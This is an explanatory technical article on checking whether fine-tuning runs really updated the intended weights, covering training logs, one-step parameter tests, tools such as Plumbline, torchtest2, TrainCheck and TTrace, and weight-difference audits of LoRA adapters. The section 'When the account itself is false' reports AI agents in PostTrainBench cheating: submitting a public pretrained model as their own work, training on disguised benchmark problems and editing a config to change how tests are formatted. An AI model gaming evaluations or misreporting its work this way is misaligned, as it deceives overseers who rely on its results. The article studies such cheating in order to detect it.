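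If a run goes through the data more than once, a verifier with the unsmoothed log can compare the average loss of each full pass. An inert run covers the same examples with the same weights each time, so these averages should be almost identical. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can still cause small differences. In a healthy run, the average usually drops from the first pass to the second. For a run with a single pass, the trainer can measure the loss on one fixed set of examples at the start and at the end. A clear difference means that something in the model changed, though in some image models that could be just the running averages in the normalization layers.

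### What a normal loss missed at Amazon

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before its teams commit to a long run. The system tests each stage of a run separately, against a reference that the code under test did not produce. The data check compares the tokens and the loss mask, which marks the tokens that count towards the loss, with those from the model's official template. Other checks compare the loaded weights with the released checkpoint, and the state of a resumed run with its state when it was saved. An optimizer check recalculates the loss and the update at higher precision.

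To test the layers themselves, Plumbline trains the first few layers of the model for one step and compares the gradients g with those from the model's own published code, g_ref:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

A group of layers fails if s is more than four times the measured noise. The noise is the difference between two identical runs or the difference between the reference run in bf16 (a 16-bit number format) and in 32-bit numbers, whichever is larger. Among the steps that Wen and colleagues examined, s was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known defect and at least 4.35 times the noise in the defective steps that failed. The 4.35 figure covers only defects that the check caught, so it cannot show how many weaker ones would pass.

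The last group, the convergence checks, comes closest to what an outsider does with a log. Plumbline runs the published recipe on a small dataset, then trains for 100 steps each on general chat, step-by-step reasoning and questions about long documents. A run passes if its records show that it followed the recipe and trained stably.

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied the system to three frameworks and five recent open-weight models, in 13 combinations. A coding agent ran the checks and a human reviewer confirmed each problem. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

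| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss mask differed from the official release | 12 | 11 | GLM-5.3-Flash got no training on the token that ends a reply |
| Layers failed under certain settings | 14 | 6 | Some DeepSeek-V4-Flash weights received eight times their gradient |
| Failure depended on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran out of memory on long documents |
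| Optimizer updates went missing or to the wrong place | 7 | 4 | Rounding in bf16 wiped out small updates |
| Resumed run differed from its checkpoint | 5 | 5 | The optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count |
| Conversion altered the checkpoint | 10 | 5 | gpt-oss-20b loaded with some matrices transposed |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next never finished its first step |

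The nine silent problems in the optimizer and conversion rows are the most relevant to whether the right weights changed and reached the file. In the data problems, the weights did change, but the model learned something slightly different from what the trainer intended.

The checks that compare one part of training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Reading the code found two, and the convergence checks found one. These figures partly reflect the order of work, since Plumbline runs some of the comparisons before any long training starts. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed their convergence checks, which is a better measure of what a log can hide. These figures don't give a failure rate for ordinary fine-tuning, because Amazon was testing new models on software that had only just begun to support them.

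#### Two checks that a log cannot replace

Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every parameter with NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results. Loading should overwrite all of them, so any NaN that remains marks a parameter the loader skipped. In VectraYX, the skipped attention matrices in all 22 layers held random numbers that looked like weights, and Santillana needed a calculation to recognise them. NaNs would have been obvious at once. This method can't detect a parameter that received the wrong values, so Plumbline also compares the loaded weights with the original file.

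The second check trains the model for one step with the learning rate set to zero and then exports it. With common optimizers such as AdamW, the learning rate multiplies the whole update, including the weight decay, so the step should leave every weight unchanged. The exported file must match the original checkpoint bit for bit. If it doesn't, the cause is the loading, the export or an optimizer that ignores its learning rate, as in the Keras example.

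The trainer deliberately made this run change nothing, so software that never updates anything would also pass the check. The check must be paired with a step at a normal learning rate that does change the weights. It can also miss two errors that cancel out, for example if the loader transposes a matrix and the export transposes it back.

#### The transposed experts

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. When one framework loaded the released checkpoint, it transposed a matrix in each of the 32 experts, swapping rows and columns. This mistake usually causes a shape mismatch that programs detect, but these matrices are square, so their shapes stayed the same.

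The run started at a loss of 17.08, instead of the 1.48 that a correctly loaded model gives. The loss then fell, and the run passed the convergence checks, which test for stable training rather than a particular loss. Wen and colleagues found the fault by reading the conversion code and confirmed it with the one-step gradient comparison.

A reader who knew what loss to expect could have spotted the damage in the first line of the log. The model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of ln(200,000), or about 12.2. The damaged model's loss started above that, which left so much room for improvement that a steep fall was not reassuring.

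The first loss is often the most useful number in a log for an outsider, because it comes before any update. Anyone who has the base model and the first batch of data can calculate it, as long as they use the same loss mask. If their result clearly differs from the logged loss, the run probably did not start from the stated model, or the training program prepared the data differently.

### When the account itself is false

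All of these faults were honest mistakes, but in *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe a trainer that broke the rules. They asked AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code on its own, to train small language models. Each agent received a base model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours on one GPU, and had to submit a trained checkpoint. The rules forbade agents to submit any model they had not trained themselves from the base model they were given.

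An agent running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model was supposed to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After its attempts produced garbage, it submitted Qwen3-1.7B, a public model that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. The submitted model worked, scored plausibly, and had the right size and architecture.

Rank and colleagues caught this with a judge, another AI agent running GPT-5.1 Codex. The judge reads the code an agent wrote during its run and decides whether the agent trained on benchmark data and whether it used a forbidden model. The evidence was plain in this case because the agent had written in a comment in its script that it was submitting the other model after its own training had failed.

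This was the only substitution Rank and colleagues report from the main evaluation. In an earlier round with simpler instructions, a Claude agent had also downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model, and they responded by changing the instructions and adding the judge. The true number of substitutions could be higher. They acknowledge that the judge may make mistakes in both directions, and its instructions are to examine the code, not to compare the submitted weights with public models. An agent that deleted the incriminating script, or left behind a training script it had never run, would have been harder to catch. Comparing the submitted file with the public Qwen3-1.7B would have exposed an unaltered copy whatever the code looked like.

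Other agents did disguise what they had done. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 put benchmark problems into its training data and added `_custom` to the function names but otherwise left the problems unchanged. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro changed the architecture named in its model's configuration file so that the test program would format the questions differently, although it disclosed this in its final message. Because the trainer can edit this file, the architecture named in it is also part of the trainer's account.

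A flagged run received the score of the untrained base model. This penalty is a weak deterrent for an agent whose honest work makes the model worse. For example, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models submitted by Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 14.8%, against 20.4% for the untrained models. The Kimi K2.5 agent's own attempts had produced garbage, so it may have scored at least as well by cheating and getting caught as it would have by submitting its own model.

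### What a log is still good for

A detailed log turns "we fine-tuned the model" into claims that someone can test. In Jin and colleagues' example, a provider does a sixth of the agreed work. With batches of 50, that would take 1,000 steps instead of 6,000, and an honest log would show the shortfall immediately. To hide it, the provider would have to invent 5,000 more steps, with a loss, a gradient norm and a learning rate for each, and keep them consistent with one another and with the checkpoints.

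The numbers in a training log are easier to invent if the trainer can wait to see what the verifier asks for. To prevent this, the trainer can commit to the log by publishing a hash of it at regular intervals during the run, along with hashes of the data order and the checkpoints. If the trainer later changes a single number, the hash no longer matches. A false log can still have a valid hash, but the trainer must choose the false numbers before knowing which of them the verifier will check, for instance by repeating a randomly chosen part of the training.

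## Testing a single training step

A verifier who can run the trainer's program can copy the model's parameters, let the program take one training step and see which parameters changed, without having to rely on the program's log.

```
should_change = the parameters that the run claims to train
before = a copy of every parameter in the model

clear the gradients
compute the loss on one batch
run the backward pass
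grads = a copy of every gradient
run one optimizer step

for each parameter p in the model:
    change = largest absolute difference between p and before[p]
    if p is in should_change and change == 0:
        report "p did not move"
    if p is not in should_change and change > 0:
        report "p moved but should be frozen"
```

The list `should_change` has to come from the trainer's description of the run, not from the `requires_grad` flags. A test based on the flags could have passed the image classifier with the frozen head. The loop also has to iterate over the parameters of the model that computes the loss, not the optimizer's list. Otherwise, the test would pass even if the optimizer updates tensors the model no longer uses.

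Copying every parameter takes about 14 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters in bf16. Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, records a hash of each tensor instead. A hash shows that a tensor changed but not by how much.

### Finding where the update stopped

When a parameter should have moved and did not, its gradient and the optimizer's list usually narrow down the cause.

| Gradient | In the optimizer's list? | Likely cause |
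|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | The parameter is frozen, or the loss does not depend on it |
| Exactly zero | Yes | Another weight with the value zero blocks the gradient, or part of the network is dead |
| Not zero | No | The programmer left the parameter out, or other software replaced it after creating the optimizer |
| Not zero | Yes | The learning rate is zero, or the update is too small to register |

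The tester should compare the tensor objects themselves, because a replacement tensor can have the same name and shape as the original. Gwardys's library torchtest2 does this, and also detects an optimizer created for a different copy of the model.

A parameter can also stay unchanged for harmless reasons. Some models skip whole layers at random during training, and torchtest2 at first raised false alarms on three of them because the skipped layers had no gradient. Gwardys fixed this by repeating the check with other random seeds. Many training programs raise the learning rate gradually from zero, so the first step may change nothing. Running a few more steps shows whether either of these is the reason.

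### The first step of a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter with the default initialization has a parameter that should stay still at first. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, a rank-1 adapter and a scaling factor α/r of 2. Let A = (0.3, −0.1) and B = (0, 0), and suppose the input x is (2, 1) and the gradient g at the layer's output is (0.4, −0.2). Then Ax = 0.5, and the gradients are

- for B: 2 × 0.5 × (0.4, −0.2) = (0.4, −0.2)
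- for A: 2 × (0 × 0.4 + 0 × −0.2) × (2, 1) = (0, 0)

Adam's first step is about the size of the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.0001, B becomes (−0.0001, 0.0001) and A does not change.

If the second step has the same x and g, the gradient of A is

2 × (−0.0001 × 0.4 + 0.0001 × −0.2) × (2, 1) = (−0.00024, −0.00012)

and A starts to move. Its first movement is slightly smaller than the learning rate, because Adam averages the new gradient with the zero from the step before. With Adam's usual settings it comes to about 0.74 times the learning rate.

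| | Largest change in B | Largest change in A |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.0001 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.0002 | 0.000074 |

It is therefore normal for A to be unchanged after one step, but an unchanged B is a fault unless the learning rate was still zero. After two steps with a working learning rate, both matrices should have changed. Weight decay can change A on the first step, but only slightly. At a typical strength of 0.01, it shrinks each entry of A by a millionth of its value, so an entry of 0.3 would fall by 0.0000003. If the first change in A is as large as the learning rate, that suggests another cause, such as a different initialization or the noise that private training adds.

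The expected size is useful for full fine-tuning too, because it can expose an optimizer that ignores the logged learning rate, as in the Keras example. But Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its first step barely changes if a fault multiplies every gradient by eight. To find that kind of fault, the tester has to compare the gradients themselves with a reference, as Plumbline does.

The prediction also fails for extremely small gradients. Adam adds a constant, usually 0.00000001, to the number it divides by, so a gradient well below that constant produces a much smaller step. Gwardys ran into this with EdgeNeXt, an image model that multiplies the output of some branches by a millionth at the start of training. The gradients in those branches were so small that Adam's update left the weights unchanged, and torchtest2 wrongly reported a failure. It now gives a warning instead.

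### Results on deliberately broken models

Torchtest2 runs 18 checks on a model using one batch of data. Besides testing which parameters change, it checks for problems such as inputs that have no effect on the output and examples that influence one another's results. To measure how well it works, Gwardys injected 17 kinds of silent fault into 103 image, language and audio models. Gwardys had also used these models to improve the tool. A later test was fairer because it used a frozen version of the tool and 191 models from families not used in its development.

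Torchtest2 detected 78% of the faults in the unseen models, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 80%. The checks from torchtest, an older library from 2019, detected 40%. A monitor that checked 100 training steps for problems such as vanishing gradients or a loss that does not fall detected 48%. Gwardys wrote this monitor and chose its thresholds, so 48% is not a score for any published tool. A fault counted as detected only if the tool failed the model with the fault and passed the same model without it.

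The results for the unseen models cover 15 of the 17 kinds of fault. Gwardys reports them by fault, not by check, but some faults correspond closely to one part of the one-step test. The last column of the table gives the results of a common manual test, which trains on one batch and passes if the loss falls by at least 10%.

| Injected fault | torchtest2 | torchtest | Monitor | One-batch training |
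|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer lacks the last layer | 94% | 76% | 87% | 2% |
| Learning rate is zero | 94% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| Layer declared frozen still trains | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient cut off in mid-network | 94% | 76% | 87% | 1% |
| All 15 kinds | 78% | 40% | 48% | 22% |

When the optimizer omitted the last layer, all three automatic tools flagged every broken model. Their scores differ because they also flagged some healthy ones: 6% for torchtest2, 13% for the monitor and 24% for torchtest. Torchtest requires every trainable parameter to change in one step, so it flags a model in which a layer of zeros blocks the gradient at first. It would flag a healthy LoRA adapter for the same reason.

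An early version of torchtest2 had the same problem. Its parameter-change check failed 49 of 306 runs on healthy models. Gwardys then changed the check to give a warning instead of a failure when an unmoved parameter has a gradient of exactly zero. After that, it failed 6 of 308 runs and gave a warning in 44. So torchtest2's main advantage in checking parameters that should move is that it raises fewer false alarms. The other tools have no check for parameters that should stay fixed.

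The user has to tell torchtest2 by name which layers are frozen. In the first set of models, its check on those layers missed some cases in T5 and BART, two language models that use one matrix in several places under different names. The tool recognized only one of the names and ignored the others without a warning. A verifier who writes a one-step test should make sure that every name on the trainer's list matches a parameter in the model.

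Injected faults are easier to find than most real ones. Jiang and colleagues have published 18 of the 20 errors they used to test TrainCheck, and Gwardys judged that torchtest2 could in principle detect only 3 of these. Gwardys rebuilt two of them, and the tool gave a warning for each. The third needed an old version of a library. Of 28 PyTorch bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, 9 were silent. Three of those were errors torchtest2 could in principle detect, and it flagged all three.

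Most of the other silent errors were in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the data loading or the communication between GPUs. Torchtest2 takes a model and a batch and runs its own training step, so it never executes most of that code. A verifier can cover more of it by running one step of the trainer's real program with the same command and settings as the full run.

### Rules learned from working runs

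Torchtest2's rules are written by hand, whereas TrainCheck infers its rules from training programs known to be sound, such as official tutorials. It records the function calls in these programs and the changes in their models and optimizers, then uses five templates to generate possible rules. One template requires a certain event to happen during a certain call. For example, the model's parameters must change during an optimizer step. Other templates require two tensors to stay equal or calls to come in a fixed order.

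Many of these candidate rules hold only some of the time. For example, a layer's weights should be equal across GPUs if the program duplicates the layer, but not if it splits the layer between them. For each rule, TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the recorded cases where the rule held from those where it failed. It attaches that condition to the rule, or drops the rule if it finds none. It then applies the remaining rules to a new run while it is in progress.

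TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 errors, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found only two between them, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck's detection rate depends on having suitable examples to learn from. It found on average 91% of the 18 errors when it learned from two working runs of the same program under other settings, and 76% when it learned from five randomly chosen tutorials.

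TrainCheck's false-positive rate on programs without known bugs was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. Someone still has to read the reports to tell which violations are real. For the Accelerate user whose optimizer held the wrong tensors, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Many of the real ones showed that the optimizer was doing no arithmetic on the model's parameters. Many of the false ones concerned features of the tutorial that the user's model did not have.

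An outsider could apply these rules to a private program without a reference copy of it, because the rules can come from public tutorials. But for the one-step test, the verifier still needs a list of the parameters this trainer promised to change, which can't be learned from a tutorial.

### Comparing a distributed step with a reference

Large models train on many GPUs, each of which may hold only a slice of a weight matrix. Every slice can move and still move by the wrong amount, for instance because the GPUs failed to add up their gradients. A separate team, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, tests for this by running one training step twice, once on many GPUs and once with a trusted program on a single GPU. Both runs start with the same weights and data. TTrace joins the slices back into whole tensors and compares the layer outputs, the gradients and the updated parameters:

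relative error = ‖reference − distributed‖ / ‖reference‖

Some difference is normal, because the GPUs add numbers in a different order and round differently. To estimate how much difference to expect, TTrace runs the reference program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. The difference between these two runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding errors. In the plotted examples, rounding errors were about as large as the precision of bf16, while errors from bugs were about 100 times larger.

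TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the team reproduced in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, and in a related library. One bug stopped parameters from updating, and another made the program train the wrong model. TTrace also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. The 11 known bugs were limited to those the team could find in public reports and reproduce, so the detection rate is not an estimate of how many unknown bugs TTrace would find.

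In the team's test of one bug, the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%, while TTrace detected the bug in one step and 54 seconds. Wen and colleagues cite a later version of the system, nnTrace, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

This method depends on a correct reference. If both programs leave a parameter out of the optimizer, it doesn't change in either one and the comparison passes. A verifier should therefore also compare the parameters before and after the step. The reference model also has to fit on one GPU, so the team suggests testing a smaller version of a very large model. That test could miss a fault that appears only at full size.

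### What an outsider needs, and what a pass leaves open

To run a one-step test, an outsider needs the trainer's code and settings, the base model, one batch of data and a machine that can train the model. The batch can contain any examples in the right format that use the parts of the model that should train, so the trainer doesn't have to share confidential data. The software versions and hardware should match the original run, because the Opacus fault appeared with one version of PEFT on a GPU and disappeared on a CPU.

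The test is fast for small models. A full torchtest2 check took a median of one second on a laptop with a GPU, and six seconds for a language model with 91 million parameters. A customer of a closed fine-tuning service can't run the test, but can ask the provider to run it and send the output. This is useful if the provider is honest and wants to find mistakes, but a dishonest provider can pass the test with working code and then never run that code on the customer's job.

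Even if the trainer is honest, a fault can start after the first step. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM error, the faulty limit on gradients first took effect in the second step, so a test of the first step would have missed it. They also describe a PyTorch compiler bug that could stop a model from updating if one step ran the forward pass without a backward pass. A test of one ordinary step would not have triggered it. Repeating the comparison at intervals during the full run would catch both kinds of fault if the tester also compared the copies of each weight on different GPUs.

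A one-step test would also miss the two errors that TrainCheck missed. In one, the program miscounted its steps and stopped training too early. In the other, the training was correct but the function that saved the checkpoint corrupted the weights it was saving.

A tester can extend the test to saving and loading by writing a checkpoint after the step, loading it in a new process with the software that users will run, and comparing the loaded weights with those in the training process's memory. SOFT's code would have failed this test. But the checkpoint comes from a one-step run, so passing shows only that the software can save and load a trained model, and the trainer may still deliver the wrong file.

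## Comparing the weights before and after

A one-step test shows whether the trainer's program can change the right weights. To find out what the full run did to the model that a customer received, a verifier can subtract the base model from it. For each tensor, the weight difference is

ΔW = W′ − W

where W is the tensor in the base model and W′ is the same tensor in the delivered checkpoint. The verifier needs both checkpoints and a statement from the trainer of what should have changed, but no training data or code. The audit has five steps:

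1. Get both checkpoints, note the exact version of each, and hash the files.
2. List the tensors in each checkpoint and pair them by name and shape.
3. Put both tensors of each pair into the same number format.
4. Subtract one from the other and measure the difference.
5. Compare the pattern of differences with the trainer's statement.

### Getting two files that can be compared

The hashes record which files the verifier compared. If the base file and the delivered file have the same hash, the run changed nothing. Different hashes are weaker evidence that the parameters changed, because saving the same tensors in another order also changes the hash.

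The exact version of the base model matters even when the publisher is honest. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how fine-tuning changed thirteen released models. Before subtracting the base weights, Altaf checked that each model descended from its supposed base by computing the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity was at least 0.99 for ordinary fine-tuned models and 0.20 to 0.60 for maths and coding models with much more extra training. But it was 0.00 between the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and the main release of its base model.

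Altaf found a much better match, with a similarity of 0.995, in a checkpoint from late in the base model's training, published on a separate branch. The model's documentation does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf has not confirmed the cause with the developers. A verifier who subtracted the main release's weights would have found huge changes in every matrix and could have mistaken them for heavy training.

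Tensor names can also mislead. In VectraYX, adding an adapter renamed the attention matrices. Someone who copies a model may rename tensors on purpose. In 2024 a team at Stanford released Llama3-V, and social media users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest, with some variables renamed. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the team apologised. In *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights*, an outsider, TomoshibiAkira (2024), published a script that compares the two models, starting by listing the tensor names in both sets of files.

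Layers with the same number in two models don't always correspond. *FNF* (2026), a paper on identifying copied models, describes how SOLAR-10.7B's developers started from the 32 layers of Mistral-7B and expanded the model to 48. Pairing the layers by number would compare some of them with the wrong originals.

Tied weights cause a smaller problem. Many language models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. One file may store this matrix once and another may store it twice under different names, so the second file appears to have an extra tensor. Training the output layer of such a model also changes its input layer, so a trainer could not have kept a promise to change only one of them.

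#### Number formats and quantized releases

Converting bf16 numbers to 32-bit floats is exact, so a verifier with two bf16 files can convert both and subtract. If the base model is stored in 32-bit floats and the delivered model in bf16, the verifier should round the base to bf16 before subtracting. Otherwise rounding will make nearly every entry differ, even in frozen tensors.

A quantized release makes the comparison much less sensitive. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight as one of a few levels, for instance 16. Suppose the levels for a block of weights run from −0.06 to 0.06 in steps of 0.008, and training moved a typical weight by 0.0002. Only about 2% or 3% of the weights would land on a different level. With smaller updates, the trained and untrained models could be identical after quantization. The verifier should ask for the unquantized weights. If the trainer no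 longer has them, the next best option is to quantize the base model with the same program and settings and compare it with the release.

The verifier should also exclude from the comparison the running averages in normalization layers, which the forward pass updates without using gradients. If only these averages changed, the program ran data through the model but didn't train it.

### Measuring the difference

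No single measure catches every fault. In the table, ‖W‖ is the norm of a matrix.

| Measure | Calculation | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | Check whether every entry of W′ equals the same entry of W | An inert run, or any edit to a frozen tensor | The size of the change |
| Maximum change | Largest absolute entry of ΔW | An edit to a single weight | How widely the change is spread |
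| Share of changed entries | Number of entries that moved by more than a threshold, divided by all entries | Training that reached only part of a tensor | A large change to a few entries |
| Relative displacement | ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ | A barely trained tensor, or the wrong base model | A small edit to a few entries |

For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries are all about 0.02 in size has a norm of about 82. If someone changes one entry by 0.01, the share of changed entries is 0.000006% and the relative displacement is 0.012%. Either figure would look like zero in a printed summary. But the maximum change is 0.01, half the size of a typical weight, and the test for exact equality fails.

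An outside checker can also compare the maximum change with the learning rate. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.00001 should rarely move any weight by much more than 0.01. A change of 0.5 would suggest that the trainer used other settings or edited the weight by hand.

The share of changed entries is harder to interpret, because a low share doesn't prove that the trainer froze most of the model. *TopoTuner*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning selected parts of a model, counts a parameter as changed if it moved by more than a millionth. By this measure, full fine-tuning on school maths problems changed 14.6% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B-Base, 27.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and 31.5% in Mistral 7B, although all the parameters were trainable. In Altaf's own runs, which kept the weights in 32-bit numbers, at most about one weight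 in 100,000 was exactly unchanged. The two counts use different thresholds, and rounding in bf16 can also leave many entries unchanged.

*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) also uses relative displacement to measure the size of an update, in models that analyse satellite images. Altaf found values of 1% to 13% for seven general-purpose models trained to follow instructions. In the maths and coding models, the updates were about as large as the weights. But two later stages of OLMo's training moved the weights by less than 0.5%, so a small value does not prove that a run failed.

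Some papers use the term "relative change" for a different number. *TopoTuner* divides each weight's change by its starting value and averages the results. A move from 0.00001 to 0.00003 counts as a 200% change, although its effect on the model is probably tiny. This average was 12.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and a verifier should not compare it with a relative displacement.

### Testing whether an adapter was merged

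If the trainer delivers an adapter as a separate file, the base weights should be identical to the original and B should no longer be zero, at least with the default initialization. If the trainer merged the adapter into the base model, the verifier can no longer see A and B, but the difference ΔW still has a recognisable structure.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

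Each pattern maps one direction in the layer's input, v, to one direction in its output, u, with a strength σ. The directions u and v are called singular vectors, and σ is called a singular value. The number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank.

Merging an adapter adds (α/r)BA to the weight matrix. Every column of BA is a combination of the r columns of B, so the rank of BA can't be higher than r. Merging a rank-16 adapter into a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix therefore produces a difference with at most 16 non-zero singular values out of 4,096. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. Altaf counted the singular values that were at least 1% of the largest one, and the thirteen released updates had between 91% and 99% of the maximum possible number.

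#### Allowing for rounding

The limit of 16 is exact only until the trainer rounds the merged weights. Rounding adds a small, almost random error to each entry, and a random matrix normally has full rank.

In the matrix with entries of about 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so the typical rounding error is about 0.000035. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with errors of this size has a largest singular value of

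0.000035 × (√4096 + √4096) ≈ 0.0045

Suppose the adapter changed the matrix by 1% of its norm, or 0.82, spread evenly over the adapter's 16 directions. Each of the 16 singular values of the change would be 0.82/√16, or about 0.2, which is more than 40 times the largest singular value due to rounding. A plot of the singular values would show 16 large ones, then a steep drop.

A function that simply returns the rank can miss this drop. PyTorch's function counts every singular value above a threshold, which *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) gives as

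τ = max(m, n) × σ_max × ε

where m and n are the dimensions of the matrix, σ_max is its largest singular value and ε is the precision of the number format. With 32-bit numbers, the threshold in this example is about 0.0001. That is far below 0.0045, so the function would count almost all 4,096 singular values and the adapter would look like full fine-tuning. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* uses ten times the default threshold to stay above calculation errors, but even that would be too low here.

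Altaf's method is better suited to released files. It simulates the rounding error for each matrix and counts only singular values above the largest one that rounding alone produced. In most of the released updates, 91% to 100% of the singular values exceeded this threshold. In OLMo's two small later stages, only 13% and 3% did, so rounding can hide much of a genuine update.

#### Reading the result

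A count below 16 is normal for a rank-16 adapter. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters of many ranks on two language models and found that the adapters' stable rank grew much more slowly than their nominal rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. It would be 16 if an adapter used 16 directions equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominated. The weakest directions of a real adapter may therefore be too small to stand out from rounding.

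A count above 16 can also have an innocent explanation. PiSSA starts with a non-zero product B₀A₀ and subtracts it from the base weights. After merging, the difference from the original base is BA − B₀A₀ (with a scaling factor of 1), which can have a rank of up to 32. Merging two rank-16 adapters one after the other can also produce a rank of up to 32. The trainer's statement should therefore include the initialization and any earlier adapters.

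If the trainer also supplies the adapter file, the verifier can calculate the expected difference and compare it with the observed one entry by entry, allowing for rounding. The calculation needs the correct scaling factor, which depends on the LoRA variant. According to Hugging Face's documentation, rsLoRA multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. When α and r are both 16, this makes the update four times as large without changing its rank.

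The test can catch a provider who charges for full fine-tuning but trains a cheaper adapter. It is weaker against a provider who expects it, because adding faint noise to the merged weights can raise the count. The steep drop after the first 16 values would still be suspicious unless the noise was strong enough to hide it, and noise that strong could damage the model.

### What LoRA does to the singular vectors

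Merged adapters can also leave a trace in the singular vectors of the full weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models trained by the two methods. They took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values from each fine-tuned matrix and compared them with the singular vectors of the base matrix. They called a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every base vector was below a chosen threshold.

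Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruder dimensions among their top ten vectors, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added new ones. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA models had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. In the smaller RoBERTa, they appeared consistently up to rank 16. Four variants of LoRA, including PiSSA, also produced them.

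The two methods can reach similar accuracy on the task they were used to train, so this difference may not show in a test score, but it does affect the model's other abilities. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths with a rank-256 adapter and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the maths test fell by 0.1%, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language ability shrank by a third.

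Intruder dimensions are less reliable evidence of how someone trained a model than the rank of ΔW. Their number depends on the learning rate, the scaling constant α and the amount of data. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths had none, much like full fine-tuning, and training only B with A frozen sharply reduced their number. Shuttleworth and colleagues explain that adding a strong pattern built from a random vector to a weight matrix should be enough to create an intruder dimension without any training.

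### Methods that freeze half of the adapter

An unchanged A or B matrix can be a fault or part of the method. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth, 2026) describes several methods that freeze one or both matrices on purpose.

| Method | Should stay at its starting value | Should change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | Neither A nor B | A and B |
| MiCA | B | A |
| PiCa, LoRA-FA, FFA-LoRA | A | B |
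| LoRA-XS | A and B | A small r by r matrix between them |

LoRA-FA freezes half of the adapter to save memory, and FFA-LoRA does so for training on private data held by several parties. A half-frozen adapter can still learn. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth trained rank-2 adapters to rewrite sentences in a fixed format that the base model never produced. Ordinary LoRA, with about as many trainable parameters as the version with B frozen, got the format right 80% of the time. With A frozen, the score was 77% or 78%, depending on the starting values, and with B frozen it was 58% or 65%.

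The expected pattern therefore has to come from the trainer's description of the method, preferably written before the run. A trainer who can name the method afterwards can explain away a matrix that should have changed but didn't. MiCA allows a further check because it fills B with the singular vectors of the base matrix that have the smallest singular values. A verifier with the base model can calculate these vectors and compare them with B. If the two span different subspaces, the trainer used another base model or another method.

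### When the base model is missing or untrusted

All of these measures depend on the "before" file. Suppose a provider delivers a model W′ and can choose the base file afterwards. The provider can generate a random rank-16 matrix M and present W′ − M as the base. The difference will then have rank 16, affect exactly the right tensors and pass the whole comparison, even if no training took place.

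A hash of the base model prevents this only if the provider published it before the run, as Jin and colleagues require, because any substitute file would then have to match the hash. For a public base model, a copy of the original version kept by an independent source serves the same purpose.

If there is no hash and no base file, customers may be able to reconstruct the base model from several merged adapters. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, present a method called Spectral DeTuning as an attack. A company might release only models with safety training and assume that nobody can recover the earlier version. Each released matrix has the form

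W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the shared base and Mᵢ is a merged adapter of low rank. The method starts by taking the average of the released matrices as its estimate of W, then repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the estimate from each released matrix and keep only the r strongest patterns of the result. This gives an estimate of each Mᵢ.
2. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its released matrix and average the results. This gives a better estimate of W.

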